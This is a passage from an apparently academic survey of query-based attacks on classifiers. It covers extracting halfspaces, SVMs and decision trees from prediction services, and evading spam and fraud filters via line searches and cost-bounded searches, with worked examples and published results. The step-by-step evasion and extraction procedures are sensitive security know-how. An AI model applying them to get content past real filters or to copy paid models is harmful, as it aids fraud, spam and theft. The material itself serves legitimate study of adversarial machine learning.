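| Intervals of width at least 0.1, scores in [0,1] | 2 | 20 to 22 | between 20 and 22·log(1/ε) for moderate ε |
| All intervals | 2 | infinite | at least 1/ε |
| Halfspaces in the plane | 3 | infinite | at least 1/ε |

Hanneke and Yang also proved that the worst-case value of almost every earlier measure, including the disagreement coefficient, equals the star number. They credit Dasgupta with observing that most classes of interest seem to be like intervals, for which active learning is essentially no better than passive learning in the worst case. Binary search on a threshold is therefore a poor guide to what an adversary with a pool can expect.

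### When the adversary has the wrong class

CAL is safe only if the class contains the deployed classifier. Otherwise, a label that the adversary deduces may be wrong, and a single query can eliminate the best approximation in the class. Theorists call learning without this assumption agnostic. Suppose the best classifier in the class disagrees with the deployed one on a fraction ν of inputs, and the adversary wants to come within ε of that best classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the standard bounds, up to logarithmic factors: d(ν + ε)/ε² labels for a passive learner, and d·θ·ν²/ε² for an active learner based on disagreement.

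With ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the passive learner needs on the order of 600d labels and the active learner 25d·θ. The active bound is therefore much lower than the passive one if θ is 2 (50d), but much higher if θ is 100 (2,500d).

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed θ from the leading term for every class. The new leading term is always smaller than the passive count, by a factor proportional to ν, so in the example it stays near 25d however large θ is. This settled a question open for about two decades. An adversary trying to copy a bank's decision tree with a halfspace therefore has more to gain from choosing its queries than the older theory implied.

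Hanneke and Yang's lower bound of min(s, 1/ε) still holds, because an agnostic learner must also handle the case in which the class contains the hidden classifier. Hanneke's theorem makes the most difference when the misfit ν is much larger than ε.

The agnostic model also allows the same input to receive different labels at different times, whereas an undefended classifier always gives the same input the same label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) studies this deterministic case for passive learners. It leaves the active version open but suggests that active learning may have a significant advantage there.

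### A thousand points on a circle

All the lower bounds in terms of the star number assume that the adversary queries natural inputs. This assumption makes a large difference for halfspaces in the plane.

Suppose 1,000 natural inputs are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 0.36° apart, and the hidden halfspace either accepts all of them or rejects exactly one. A halfspace can reject any single point because a line perpendicular to the radius through that point, at a distance of 0.99999 from the centre, cuts off only that point. Its neighbours reach only cos 0.36° ≈ 0.99998 in that direction.

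An adversary restricted to these points gets "accept" every time until it hits the rejected point, and each "accept" rules out one candidate. If the classifier accepts everything, the adversary cannot be sure until it has made all 1,000 queries. (This is for ε below 0.001. For a larger ε, it can output "accept everything" without a single query.)

An adversary that constructs its inputs can send points far outside the circle, such as points on a second circle of radius R = 1,000,000. The hidden rule is "accept x when u·x < c", where u is a unit vector perpendicular to the line and c is the line's distance from the centre, negative if the centre is on the rejected side. If u points in direction φ, the point on the large circle in direction ψ has u·x = R·cos(ψ − φ), so the classifier rejects it when cos(ψ − φ) ≥ c/R. For any line that crosses the small circle, c/R is at most a millionth in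 absolute value, so the classifier rejects almost exactly half of the large circle, the half centred on φ. Even a line that cuts off only one point in a thousand on the small circle splits the large circle nearly in half, so the adversary can use binary search.

1. The adversary queries three points on the large circle, 120° apart. A half-circle contains at least one of them and misses at least one. If all three answers are the same, the line misses the small circle, and all 1,000 points share that label.
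2. Otherwise, it takes an accepted and a rejected point and bisects the arc between them. After 20 queries it has located one end of the rejected half-circle to within about 0.0001°. The direction of u is 90° from there, with a total error below 0.0002°.
3. It then moves along the direction of u from −1 to 1 and bisects again. After 20 more queries it knows c to within 0.000002.

After a total of 43 queries, the adversary knows the line accurately enough to label all 1,000 points. If a point lies too close to the line to label this way, the adversary can get its label with one more query.

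The inputs do not need to be so extreme. At a radius of 1.01, just 1% outside the natural data, the rejected arc is about 16° wide, so 23 evenly spaced queries are sure to hit it. At a radius of 2, the arc is 120° wide and four are enough. To force the adversary to make a thousand queries, a defender would have to limit inputs to a radius barely larger than that of the natural data.

In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) proves a general version with m points on a parabola instead of a circle. An adversary that can query only natural inputs needs at least m/2 labels to reach an error of at most 1/(4m) with probability 3/4, even if it knows the distribution and has unlimited unlabelled data. If it can construct its queries, it can identify the correct halfspace among the m + 1 candidates with 1 + ⌈log₂m⌉ labels. For m = 1,000, it needs at least 500 labels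 with natural inputs, while 11 are enough with constructed queries.

The gap depends on this particular combination of class and data. If the adversary knew that the line passed through the centre of the circle, it could use binary search on the 1,000 natural points and identify the split with ten labels. Constructing inputs does not help against the narrow band of scores. With no accepted payment to start from, the adversary still has to try scores 0.001 apart until one passes, which can take about 1,000 queries, because no score outside the band indicates where the band is.

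### How far a large pool can replace constructed inputs

If natural traffic occasionally includes inputs far outside the circle, a patient adversary can wait for them. Sharma showed that this is enough if every region of the input space, however small or remote, has positive probability and every hyperplane has probability zero. Gaussian data meet both conditions. An adversary with an unlimited pool can then ε-learn a halfspace over n features with on the order of n·log³n·log(n/(εδ)) labels, where δ is the failure probability. This is close to the number needed with constructed queries, and the bound is the same for every distribution that meets the conditions.

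In this method, the adversary runs an algorithm designed for constructed queries. Whenever the algorithm requires a point that the adversary cannot make, the adversary waits for a natural input in nearly the same direction and queries that instead. It can measure its error on the bank's payments while drawing its queries from another dataset with wider coverage.

The adversary needs fewer labels but many more unlabelled inputs. In Sharma's simulation, the number of unlabelled inputs is exponential in the number of features even when the directions are uniform. For any pool size fixed in advance, there is a distribution meeting both conditions on which any method needs at least 1/(10ε) labels, roughly the passive rate. For Gaussian data, Sharma derives from earlier work by Diakonikolas and colleagues that keeping the number of labels logarithmic requires, for some halfspaces, a pool exponential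 in 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Both lower bounds are information-theoretic, so more computing power would not help the adversary.

### Extraction as a learning problem

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction as an experiment. The server holds a classifier f* from a publicly known class. The adversary may send up to q inputs, gets back the label of each, and then outputs its own classifier. It succeeds if that classifier's error is at most ε on a measure fixed beforehand. An ε-extraction attack has complexity q and confidence γ if it succeeds with probability at least γ for every f* in the class.

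The central observation is that any learning algorithm that constructs its own queries is already an extraction attack. If the algorithm needs q(ε, δ) queries to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, an adversary can run it unchanged as an attack with query complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ. The proof takes three lines because the definitions of learning and extraction match almost word for word. Decades of learning algorithms can therefore be used as attacks, and lower bounds on the number of queries these learners need also apply to extraction.

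The circle example supports their decision to model an attacker as constructing its own queries, since a defender who relied on the pool-based bound would expect about a thousand queries and might see 43. This decision also affects how to measure the attacker's success, because an adversary that does not know the distribution of real traffic cannot estimate how often its copy errs on it. For halfspaces through the origin, Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore use the geometric error, the distance ‖w* − w‖ between the true and recovered unit weight vectors. They acknowledge that this often has no direct relation to the error on real data. Two vectors 0.0001 apart disagree on about 0.003% of inputs if all directions are equally likely, but on far more if most of the bank's traffic lies very near the boundary.

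They state that O(d log(1/ε)) queries are enough to extract a halfspace over d features. This figure comes not from a proof but from experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, whose algorithm needed roughly 2d·log(1/ε) queries. Sharma describes a later algorithm by Hopkins and colleagues (2020) that provably labels any N given points with on the order of d·log²d·log N constructed queries. Applied to a random sample of natural inputs, it gives a proven bound close to the experimental figure for any input distribution.

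### What the attacks cost without a defence

To test the attack on halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained linear classifiers on standard datasets with the scikit-learn library and queried them on their own machine, not through a live service. They calculated the dollar amounts by multiplying the number of queries by Amazon's listed price of $0.0001 per query.

The attack is related to CAL and takes about 50 lines of MATLAB. It keeps an approximation of the version space and, at each step, constructs an input that should shrink it quickly. The largest model, trained on images of handwritten digits, had 64 features. Extracting it to a geometric error of 0.0001 took 900 queries, which cost $0.09, and every run finished within two minutes. The paper summarises this as nine cents for most halfspaces. On a breast cancer dataset, 400 queries were enough.

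No attack that sees only labels could guarantee a weight vector within ε = 0.0001 of the true one with many fewer than 900 queries. The adversary's possible outputs must include one within ε of every possible weight vector, which takes at least about (1/ε)^(d−1) outputs, and q yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^q of them. So q must be at least (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε), which is 837 for 64 features. For a model with 1,000 features, the same formula gives about 13,300 queries, or $1.33.

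The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the program stopped when ‖w* − w‖ fell below the target, and a real adversary cannot compute that distance without knowing w*. The paper reports comparable results when the program instead stopped once the copy had barely changed over the last several queries, which a real adversary could check.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked kernel support vector machines (SVMs), which can have curved boundaries. A kernel SVM computes a score from the input's similarity to stored training examples and accepts or rejects the input according to the score's sign. Tramèr and colleagues had extracted such models from labels alone by repeatedly retraining a local copy on points near its boundary, which they found by line searches that used a query at every step. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also used only labels, but they searched on the local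 copy instead. They generated random points, queried only the one whose score under the copy was closest to zero, and retrained.

| Dataset | Queries, Tramèr and colleagues' method | Accuracy | Queries, new method | Accuracy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 times |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 times |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 times |
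| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 times |

The reported reduction in queries is 5 to 224 times, although the paper's own table gives 227 as the maximum. The maximum comes from one of the four datasets. On the other three, the reduction is 5 to 11 times, but the new copies are 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, and a less accurate copy needs fewer queries. On the diabetes data, the error rises from 1.5% to 5.2%, which at the passive rate of d/ε would by itself cut the queries by a factor of about 3.5. The new method is probably better, but these runs do not show by how much.

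For decision trees, they used an algorithm by Beygelzimer and colleagues that does not discard classifiers permanently, so it can still work when the class fits the target poorly. For each input, it compares the best tree so far with the best alternative that would label the input differently. If the two have made nearly the same number of errors, it queries the input. Otherwise it queries with some probability, and gives the queried example more weight to make up for the ones it skipped. The method is pool-based, but the adversary makes its own pool by generating inputs uniformly at random.

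This attack was much more expensive, using 244,188 queries on the Adult data at a cost of about $24. The extracted tree was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the original. Tramèr and colleagues needed 18,323 queries on the same data, but their attack used answers that identified the leaf each input reached. On a small survey about steak, the new attack took only 1,334 queries and produced a tree with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for the original. If both figures refer to the same test set, the two trees disagree on at least 21% of it, so the attack produced a more accurate classifier rather than a copy.

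## Evading a classifier without learning all of it

A spammer with one message to deliver needs only a version that the spam filter accepts and that still sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues studied such adversaries in 2004 but assumed that the adversary knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek instead gave the adversary membership queries and asked how many it needs. They named the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), although the adversary can solve it without reconstructing the classifier.

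The adversary has a wanted input xᵃ, which the classifier rejects, and a cost function a(x), which measures how much worse any other input x would be for the adversary. It also starts with one rejected input and one accepted input. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any accepted input. A class of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds an accepted input whose cost equals the MAC, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting inputs. The class is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm, under the same limit on queries, always finds an accepted input that costs at most k times the MAC.

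This definition does not involve a distribution of inputs, so a copy of the filter can be wrong about nearly all real mail and still be good enough if it leads the adversary to one accepted message close to the one they want to send. Even a 99.9% accurate copy is useless if its errors are near that accepted message.

Evasion can be as hard as exact learning. If a filter over 20 yes/no features accepts only two inputs and the adversary starts with the one it likes less, finding the one it prefers is the same blind search as in the one-point class and can take about a million queries. At the other extreme, if the adversary likes all accepted inputs equally, it needs no queries, because it already has one.

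Lowd and Meek mostly study linear cost functions, a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where the weight aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The cost is uniform if every weight is 1.

### Halfspaces with continuous features

Suppose a filter flags inputs for which 2x₁ + x₂ is above 10, the adversary wants to submit (5, 4), and each unit of change to either feature costs 1. This input scores 14, so the adversary has to lower the score by 4. Lowering x₁ by 2 does this at a cost of 2, lowering x₂ by 4 costs 4, and lowering x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 2 costs 3. The adversary should change only x₁, because each unit of change to it lowers the score by 2, compared with 1 for x₂.

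The same reasoning holds for any number of features. To get an input accepted at the lowest cost, the adversary changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit. If x₁ cost 3 per unit, its ratio would be 2/3, compared with 1 for x₂, so the adversary would lower x₂ instead.

The adversary does not know the weights, but it can compare them by line search, a binary search along one feature. Suppose its accepted starting input is (1, 2).

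1. It moves from (5, 4) towards (1, 2) one feature at a time. The filter accepts (1, 4), so x₁ matters, and raising it raises the score.
2. Binary search between (1, 4) and (5, 4) puts the boundary at (3, 4).
3. From there it lowers x₁ by 1, to (2, 4), and raises x₂ until the filter flags the input, just past x₂ = 6. Two units of x₂ offset one unit of x₁, so x₂ has half the weight.
4. At equal prices x₁ has the better ratio, and a line search from the wanted input along x₁ ends at (3, 4).

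Step 4 repeats step 2 here only because the adversary used its wanted input as the flagged starting point.

Each line search stops slightly short of the boundary, so the adversary is guaranteed a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. (Here ε measures excess cost, not disagreement between classifiers.) The adversary needs one line search per feature, and the length of each grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the weights. A feature with a tiny weight would take a long search, but the adversary can stop once the feature's weight-to-cost ratio is clearly below that of the first feature found. Halfspaces with continuous features are therefore ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs.

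This method gets past the filter by estimating most of its weights, so it saves little compared with extraction.

### Halfspaces with yes/no features

Line search fails when the features are yes/no, such as whether a word appears in a message. The adversary can only add or remove a word, so a small weight may never change the classifier's answer.

Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a feature can ever change the classifier's answer is NP-complete. Suppose a filter gives four words weights of 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a fifth word a weight of 0.5. If it flags scores above 17, the fifth word matters, because a message with the words weighing 3 and 14 scores exactly 17 and adding the fifth raises it to 17.5. If the threshold is 18, the fifth word never matters, because no combination of the other four adds up to 18. Deciding whether some subset of a list of integers has a given sum is the subset-sum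 problem, which is NP-complete. The difficulty is computational, so it remains even for someone who knows the weights.

Exact reconstruction also takes many queries. Suppose a filter tracks 20 suspicious words and accepts messages that contain at most nine of them. It may also accept one particular combination of ten, which a halfspace can do by giving those ten words slightly lower weights than the rest. Ruling out such an exception means querying all 184,756 combinations of ten. But a spammer whose message contains all 20 words has little reason to search for one, because deleting any 11 words always works and the exception would only reduce that to ten.

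Lowd and Meek's algorithm exploits this tolerance. It assumes a uniform cost, which is the number of changes from the message the adversary wants to send. The adversary starts from a message the filter accepts and repeatedly tries two moves, keeping any result the filter still accepts.

- Undo one of the changes.
- Undo two of the changes and make one new change instead.

Each successful move lowers the cost by 1. When no move works, the message costs at most twice the minimum.

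To see why, suppose the score has to fall by u and the cheapest accepted message does this with m changes. The best of those changes must be worth at least u/m. Now suppose the adversary is stuck with more than 2m changes. It cannot undo any one of them, so any selection that leaves at least one out is worth less than u in total. Pick m pairs from its changes. Together they are worth less than u, so some pair is worth less than u/m, and swapping that pair for the best change would have worked. The adversary was therefore not stuck. (The full proof also handles changes that the two messages share.)

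The adversary can still stop with more changes than the minimum. Suppose the score has to fall by 6 and the available changes lower it by 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. An adversary that has made the three changes worth 2 cannot drop one, and replacing two of them with a change worth 3 lowers the score by only 5. It stops at three changes, although the two worth 3 would have been enough. The proof also depends on every change counting equally toward the total the adversary is trying to minimize, since otherwise one new change might add more to that total than the two it replaces.

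### The spam study

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both filters, which used almost 290,000 yes/no features, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set.

The simulated adversary did not know the full feature list. It could change words from one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. The algorithm ran 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each time from one spam message and one legitimate message.

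| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost ratio | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
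| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The cost ratio is the cost of the adversary's message divided by the lowest possible cost. The median ratio was between 1.11 and 1.17, and the worst was 1.5, below the guaranteed maximum of 2.

The table leaves out the runs that failed at the first step. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the adversary found no word that changed the classifier's answer, because it could swap only words in the body of the message and other features decided the label. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer would overcome this by adjusting the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, which is plausible but untested. If the failures counted as having infinite cost, the median for maximum entropy would be at about the 69th percentile of the successful runs, and the paper does not report the value at that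 percentile.

The ratio also seems to compare each result with the best possible using the same word list. Against naive Bayes, the typical message needed 34 changes with the common words and 23 with the dictionary, yet the ratio was lower for the common words. An adversary can therefore achieve a ratio near 1 and still change many words in the message. In the worst naive Bayes runs, the adversary changed more than 700 words.

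Lowd and Meek concluded on a poster about the work that the algorithms "are practical". One could argue that for the adversary with 1,000 words. But a median of 261,000 test messages for one piece of spam is far more than the 900 queries that Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed to extract a whole halfspace over 64 continuous features. Much of the difference comes from the larger number of features and the inability to use line search. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected domain knowledge to reduce the number of queries considerably.

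### Searching by cost when one region is convex

In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson (2010) skipped estimating the boundary and searched directly for a low-cost accepted input. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the method to a wider range of cost functions. The method applies to any classifier whose flagged or accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For a halfspace, both regions are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within some distance of normal traffic has a convex accepted region, and a filter that flags an input only when several linear conditions all hold has a convex flagged region.

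The adversary keeps a lower and an upper bound on the MAC and tries a cost C in between. If it can show that every input of cost C or less is flagged, C becomes the new lower bound. If it finds an accepted input of cost C, C becomes the new upper bound.

When the flagged region is convex and the cost is linear, one round of this takes few queries. In two dimensions, the inputs of cost at most C form a diamond around the wanted input. If the filter flags all four corners, it also flags the whole diamond, because the flagged region is convex. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which differs from the wanted input in a single feature.

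Suppose an adversary facing the filter that flags 2x₁ + x₂ above 10 knows that the minimum cost of an accepted input is between 1 and 6, and wants to find an accepted input whose cost is within 10% of that minimum. At each step it tries the geometric mean of its two bounds.

| Cost tried | Answers at the corners | MAC now between |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | accepts (2.55, 4) | 1 and 2.45 |
| 1.57 | flags all four | 1.57 and 2.45 |
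| 1.96 | flags all four | 1.96 and 2.45 |
| 2.19 | accepts (2.81, 4) | 1.96 and 2.19 |
| 2.07 | accepts (2.93, 4) | 1.96 and 2.07 |

After five steps and at most 20 queries, the adversary has an accepted input with a cost of 2.07, when the minimum is 2. It has not measured the weight of x₂ and knows only that changing x₂ alone would not get an input accepted at a lower cost.

The number of steps is

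L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

where C⁻ and C⁺ are the initial upper and lower bounds. L grows very slowly. Even if the initial bounds differ by a factor of a million and the target is 1%, L is 11. With 100 features, the search then takes at most 2,200 queries.

Nelson and colleagues reduce this to the order of L + √L·D by searching one direction for several steps before checking the others. For the same example, their proof gives a bound of about 1,600. They also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than D queries or fewer than L. The D bound holds because, if the adversary has made only D queries, the flagged ones lie on a flat sheet, and an accepted input that the adversary prefers could lie to one side of it.

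The search's guarantee fails if changing a feature costs nothing, because an accepted input of zero cost may then lie arbitrarily far away in that direction. The queries also cluster around the input that the adversary wants accepted, which makes the adversary's intentions easier to infer. Nelson and colleagues did not try to make the attack discreet because they wanted to find the best possible one.

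### When only the accepted region is convex

Checking the corners is not enough if the accepted region is the convex one. A round accepted region can cross a side of the diamond without touching a corner, so all four corners can be flagged even though some points between them are accepted.

Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala to test whether any accepted input costs at most C. The adversary starts from its accepted input and takes a random walk to collect roughly uniform samples of the accepted region, using membership queries to stay inside. If one of the samples costs at most C, the test ends. Otherwise, the adversary cuts the region in two through the centre of the samples and keeps the side that contains all the lower-cost inputs. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. If the adversary has not found an input that costs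 at most C after on the order of D cuts, there almost certainly isn't one.

Each cut needs on the order of D samples, and each sample takes on the order of D³ steps of the walk, so the total is on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but it comes to ten billion for 100 features. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, left open whether a deterministic method can also succeed with polynomially many queries.

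### How the measure of cost changes the answer

A linear cost, also called an ℓ₁ cost, adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature. An adversary might instead use the ℓ₂ cost, which is the straight-line distance from the input it wants. Both belong to the ℓₚ family, in which a larger p puts more weight on the largest single change.

| Convex region | Cost | Queries to get within 1 + ε of the MAC |
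|---|---|---|
| Flagged | ℓ₁, or ℓₚ with p < 1 | order of L + √L·D |
| Flagged | ℓ₂ | exponential in D for every fixed ε |
| Flagged | other finite p > 1 | exponential in D if ε < 2^((p−1)/p) − 1 |
| Accepted | ℓₚ with p ≥ 1 | order of D⁵, ignoring logarithms |
| Accepted | ℓₚ with p < 1 | no efficient general method |

These bounds come from the 2010 version. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) published a journal version under the same title. Its abstract repeats the central claim that evasion is generally efficient under ℓ₁ costs, whichever of the classifier's two regions is convex.

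For ℓ₂ distance, the exact lower bound is α^((D−2)/2) queries, where D is the number of features and α = (1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1). Getting within 10% of the minimum distance (ε = 0.1) takes at least about 1,100 queries with 10 features and more than 10³⁷ with 100. Getting within a factor of two (ε = 1) still takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features.

The jump occurs because, when the filter flags a set of queries, the adversary can be sure only about the region they enclose. Under ℓ₁ the adversary has to rule out a diamond, and the diamond's corners enclose all of it. Under ℓ₂ the adversary has to rule out a ball, and with 100 features the largest ball enclosed by the 200 corners at distance 1 has a radius of only 0.1. The corner search therefore guarantees a cost within a factor of about 10 of the minimum. Doing much better requires queries spread over the whole sphere, and the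 number needed to enclose most of the ball grows exponentially with the number of features.

This lower bound covers the class of all convex flagged regions. If the adversary knows that the classifier is a halfspace, it can estimate the weights and work out the nearest accepted point for any of these costs.

### Cheap evasion, exponential reconstruction

The ℓ₁ results show that evading a classifier can take fewer queries than extracting it. Suppose the flagged region is a cube of side 2, centred on the wanted input, with a tiny piece possibly clipped off each corner. A cube in D dimensions has 2ᴰ corners, and each can be clipped or not independently, so there are 2^(2ᴰ) possible classifiers. By the counting bound, exact reconstruction takes at least 2ᴰ queries, or 1,048,576 for 20 features.

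An adversary with an ℓ₁ cost can ignore the cube's corners, because leaving through a corner has a cost of about 20, compared with 1 through the middle of a face. The search by cost takes at most 40 queries per step, so a five-step search takes at most 200.

A copy that missed every clipped corner would still be accurate, so this example does not show that approximate reconstruction is hard. Nelson and colleagues conclude from a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal that approximately reconstructing general convex classes takes exponentially many queries in the number of features. Near-optimal evasion is easier because the adversary can stop as soon as a single input is accepted and has a low enough cost under every classifier that fits the answers so far, even if those classifiers disagree widely on other inputs.

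For halfspaces with continuous features, reconstruction and evasion have similar query complexity. Nelson and colleagues call it identical, which can only be meant roughly. Recovering a unit weight vector over 64 features to within 0.0001 takes at least 837 queries by the counting bound. Their evasion search, which needs only half the directions for a halfspace, gets within 0.01% of the minimum cost in at most about 590 queries if the initial bounds differ by a factor of 10. The two errors measure different things, but at high precision the evasion search needs fewer queries. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether the two tasks are equally hard for any class between halfspaces and general convex regions.

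Like the exact-learning algorithms, all these searches assume that the adversary can query any point in the feature space.

### Lower bounds for adversarial examples

Neural network researchers study a similar problem under the name "adversarial examples", which are inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. In their version, a fixed limit r on the size of the change replaces the cost, and the adversary usually wants to fool the classifier on many inputs rather than one.

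*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) compares an adversary limited to q queries with one that knows the classifier completely. If the fully informed adversary could cause errors on 20% of inputs by moving each one at most a distance r, the query complexity of the attack is the smallest q that lets the limited adversary cause errors on half as many, 10%, with probability at least 0.99. The limited adversary knows the distribution of inputs, the true labels and the training algorithm, but not the training data. It must make all its queries before committing to a plan for how to change every possible input.

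Their general lower bound comes from a counting argument. With q yes-or-no answers, the adversary can end up with at most 2^q plans. If no single plan succeeds against more than a fraction ρ of the classifiers that training might have produced, then 2^q·ρ must be at least 0.99, so q is at least log₂(0.99/ρ). If the best plan works against only one classifier in a million, the adversary needs at least 20 queries. By this argument, a defender benefits when the decision boundary depends heavily on training data the adversary hasn't seen.

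Because of the logarithm, the bound is useful only when ρ is extremely small. Głuch and Urbanke show that ρ can be this small for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each label, with 2m training examples in total. The classifier errs where one segment has a long gap between examples, and the adversary learns almost nothing about gaps elsewhere from a query in one stretch. The adversary therefore needs a number of queries proportional to m. For a quadratic neural network on a different artificial dataset, Głuch and Urbanke argue for a bound proportional to the number of dimensions.

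The nearest-neighbour theorem applies to an adversary that must achieve a fraction 1 − λ of the best possible attack, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the distance between the segments. It does not establish the same bound for an adversary that needs to achieve only half, which is the standard in the paper's main definition. The bound also grows with m because the adversary has to attack the whole length of both segments. A fraudster trying to get one payment through would only have to explore the area around that payment, however large the training set.

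*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers an honest tester who wants to know what fraction of inputs an adversary could exploit. For each sampled input, the tester must decide whether the classifier's label changes anywhere within distance 1. For halfspaces in the plane with ℓ₁ distance, querying the four corners of the ℓ₁ ball around the input is enough, as in the search by cost. With ℓ₂ distance, no finite number of queries is enough, because the boundary line can cut off a slice of the disc thin enough to miss every queried point.

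This impossibility holds only when the tester must answer exactly. If it may give either answer for inputs whose nearest label change lies between distance 1 and 1 + γ, it can query the corners of a polygon that fits between the circles of those two radii. The number of corners grows as 1/√γ, and a tolerance of 1% requires 23. But tolerance does not make the test possible for every simple class. If the classifier accepts only a single point in the plane, any finite set of queries can miss that point, and the tester then cannot tell whether it lies inside the disc or outside it.

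Ashtiani and colleagues also connect evasion to the defender's problem of learning a robust classifier. They consider an adversary that finds an adversarial example for every input that has one, searches only among permitted changes, and uses a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. If such an adversary exists for a class of classifiers, and the class meets a technical condition on compressing its training data, a defender can learn a robust classifier from on the order of t·log²t examples, where t = d/ε², d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the permitted error. This assumes that the class contains a classifier with no errors and no adversarial examples on the real data. Roughly speaking, the defender can add the adversary's queries to its training set and learn in the ordinary way, because the queries enlarge the set only by a constant factor.

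The theorem also implies that if robust learning is hard, no adversary can find all the adversarial examples with so few queries. Ashtiani and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that adversarial examples are then hard to find, which the proof does not support. An adversary that finds half of them, or the only one it needs, could still need few queries. They list such imperfect adversaries among the cases still to explore.

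## Answers that reveal more than a label

An accept-or-reject answer carries at most one bit, and the counting bounds in the earlier sections depend on that. For a halfspace over 64 features and a precision of 0.0001, the bound was 837 label queries. If each answer can take k values instead of two, the bound falls to 837/log₂k. Amazon's prediction service returned confidence scores with 16 significant digits when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it in 2016. Each score can carry up to about 53 bits, which lowers the bound to 16 queries.

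### Scores as equations

A logistic regression model adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

If the defender accepts inputs with p above 0.5, the classifier is a halfspace. An adversary who sees p can compute ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Each value of p therefore gives one linear equation in the n weights and the constant β, and n + 1 independent equations determine the model.

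Suppose a bank's filter uses two features, and the adversary queries three points.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.8808 | 2 | β = 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | w₁ + β = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5000 | 0 | w₂ + β = 0 |

The solution is β = 2, w₁ = −3 and w₂ = −2, so the bank accepts a payment when 3x₁ + 2x₂ < 2. Two scores would not be enough, because two equations in three unknowns have infinitely many solutions.

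Any three payments that do not lie on one line would work just as well, including three ordinary ones from a file. Constructed inputs therefore lose most of their advantage over natural ones. With a thousand natural inputs on a circle, an adversary that sees only labels may have to query all of them, but one that sees scores can find the boundary from any three. It can also send all three queries at once, since none depends on an earlier answer.

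Tramèr and colleagues extracted a logistic regression model from each of their two-class datasets in this way. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹. Without the scores, an attack based on Lowd and Meek's line searches took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many. These counts don't depend on the size of the training set, so a customer could have a service train a model on millions of records and then copy it by paying for n + 1 predictions.

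Softmax regression extends the model to c classes, with a weight vector and a constant for each. Tramèr and colleagues describe the resulting equations as non-linear, with no analytic solution, and fit the parameters numerically. With five classes and 105 features, their copy matched the original on every tested input after 530 queries. Exact scores allow an easier attack that needs only 106 independent queries, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear in the features and the classifier depends only on those ratios.

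The attacks also worked on live services. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. Copying a model of personal income took 1,485 queries, partly because Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the weights, so the adversary had to find the bin edges by line search.

### Scores that identify the leaves of a tree

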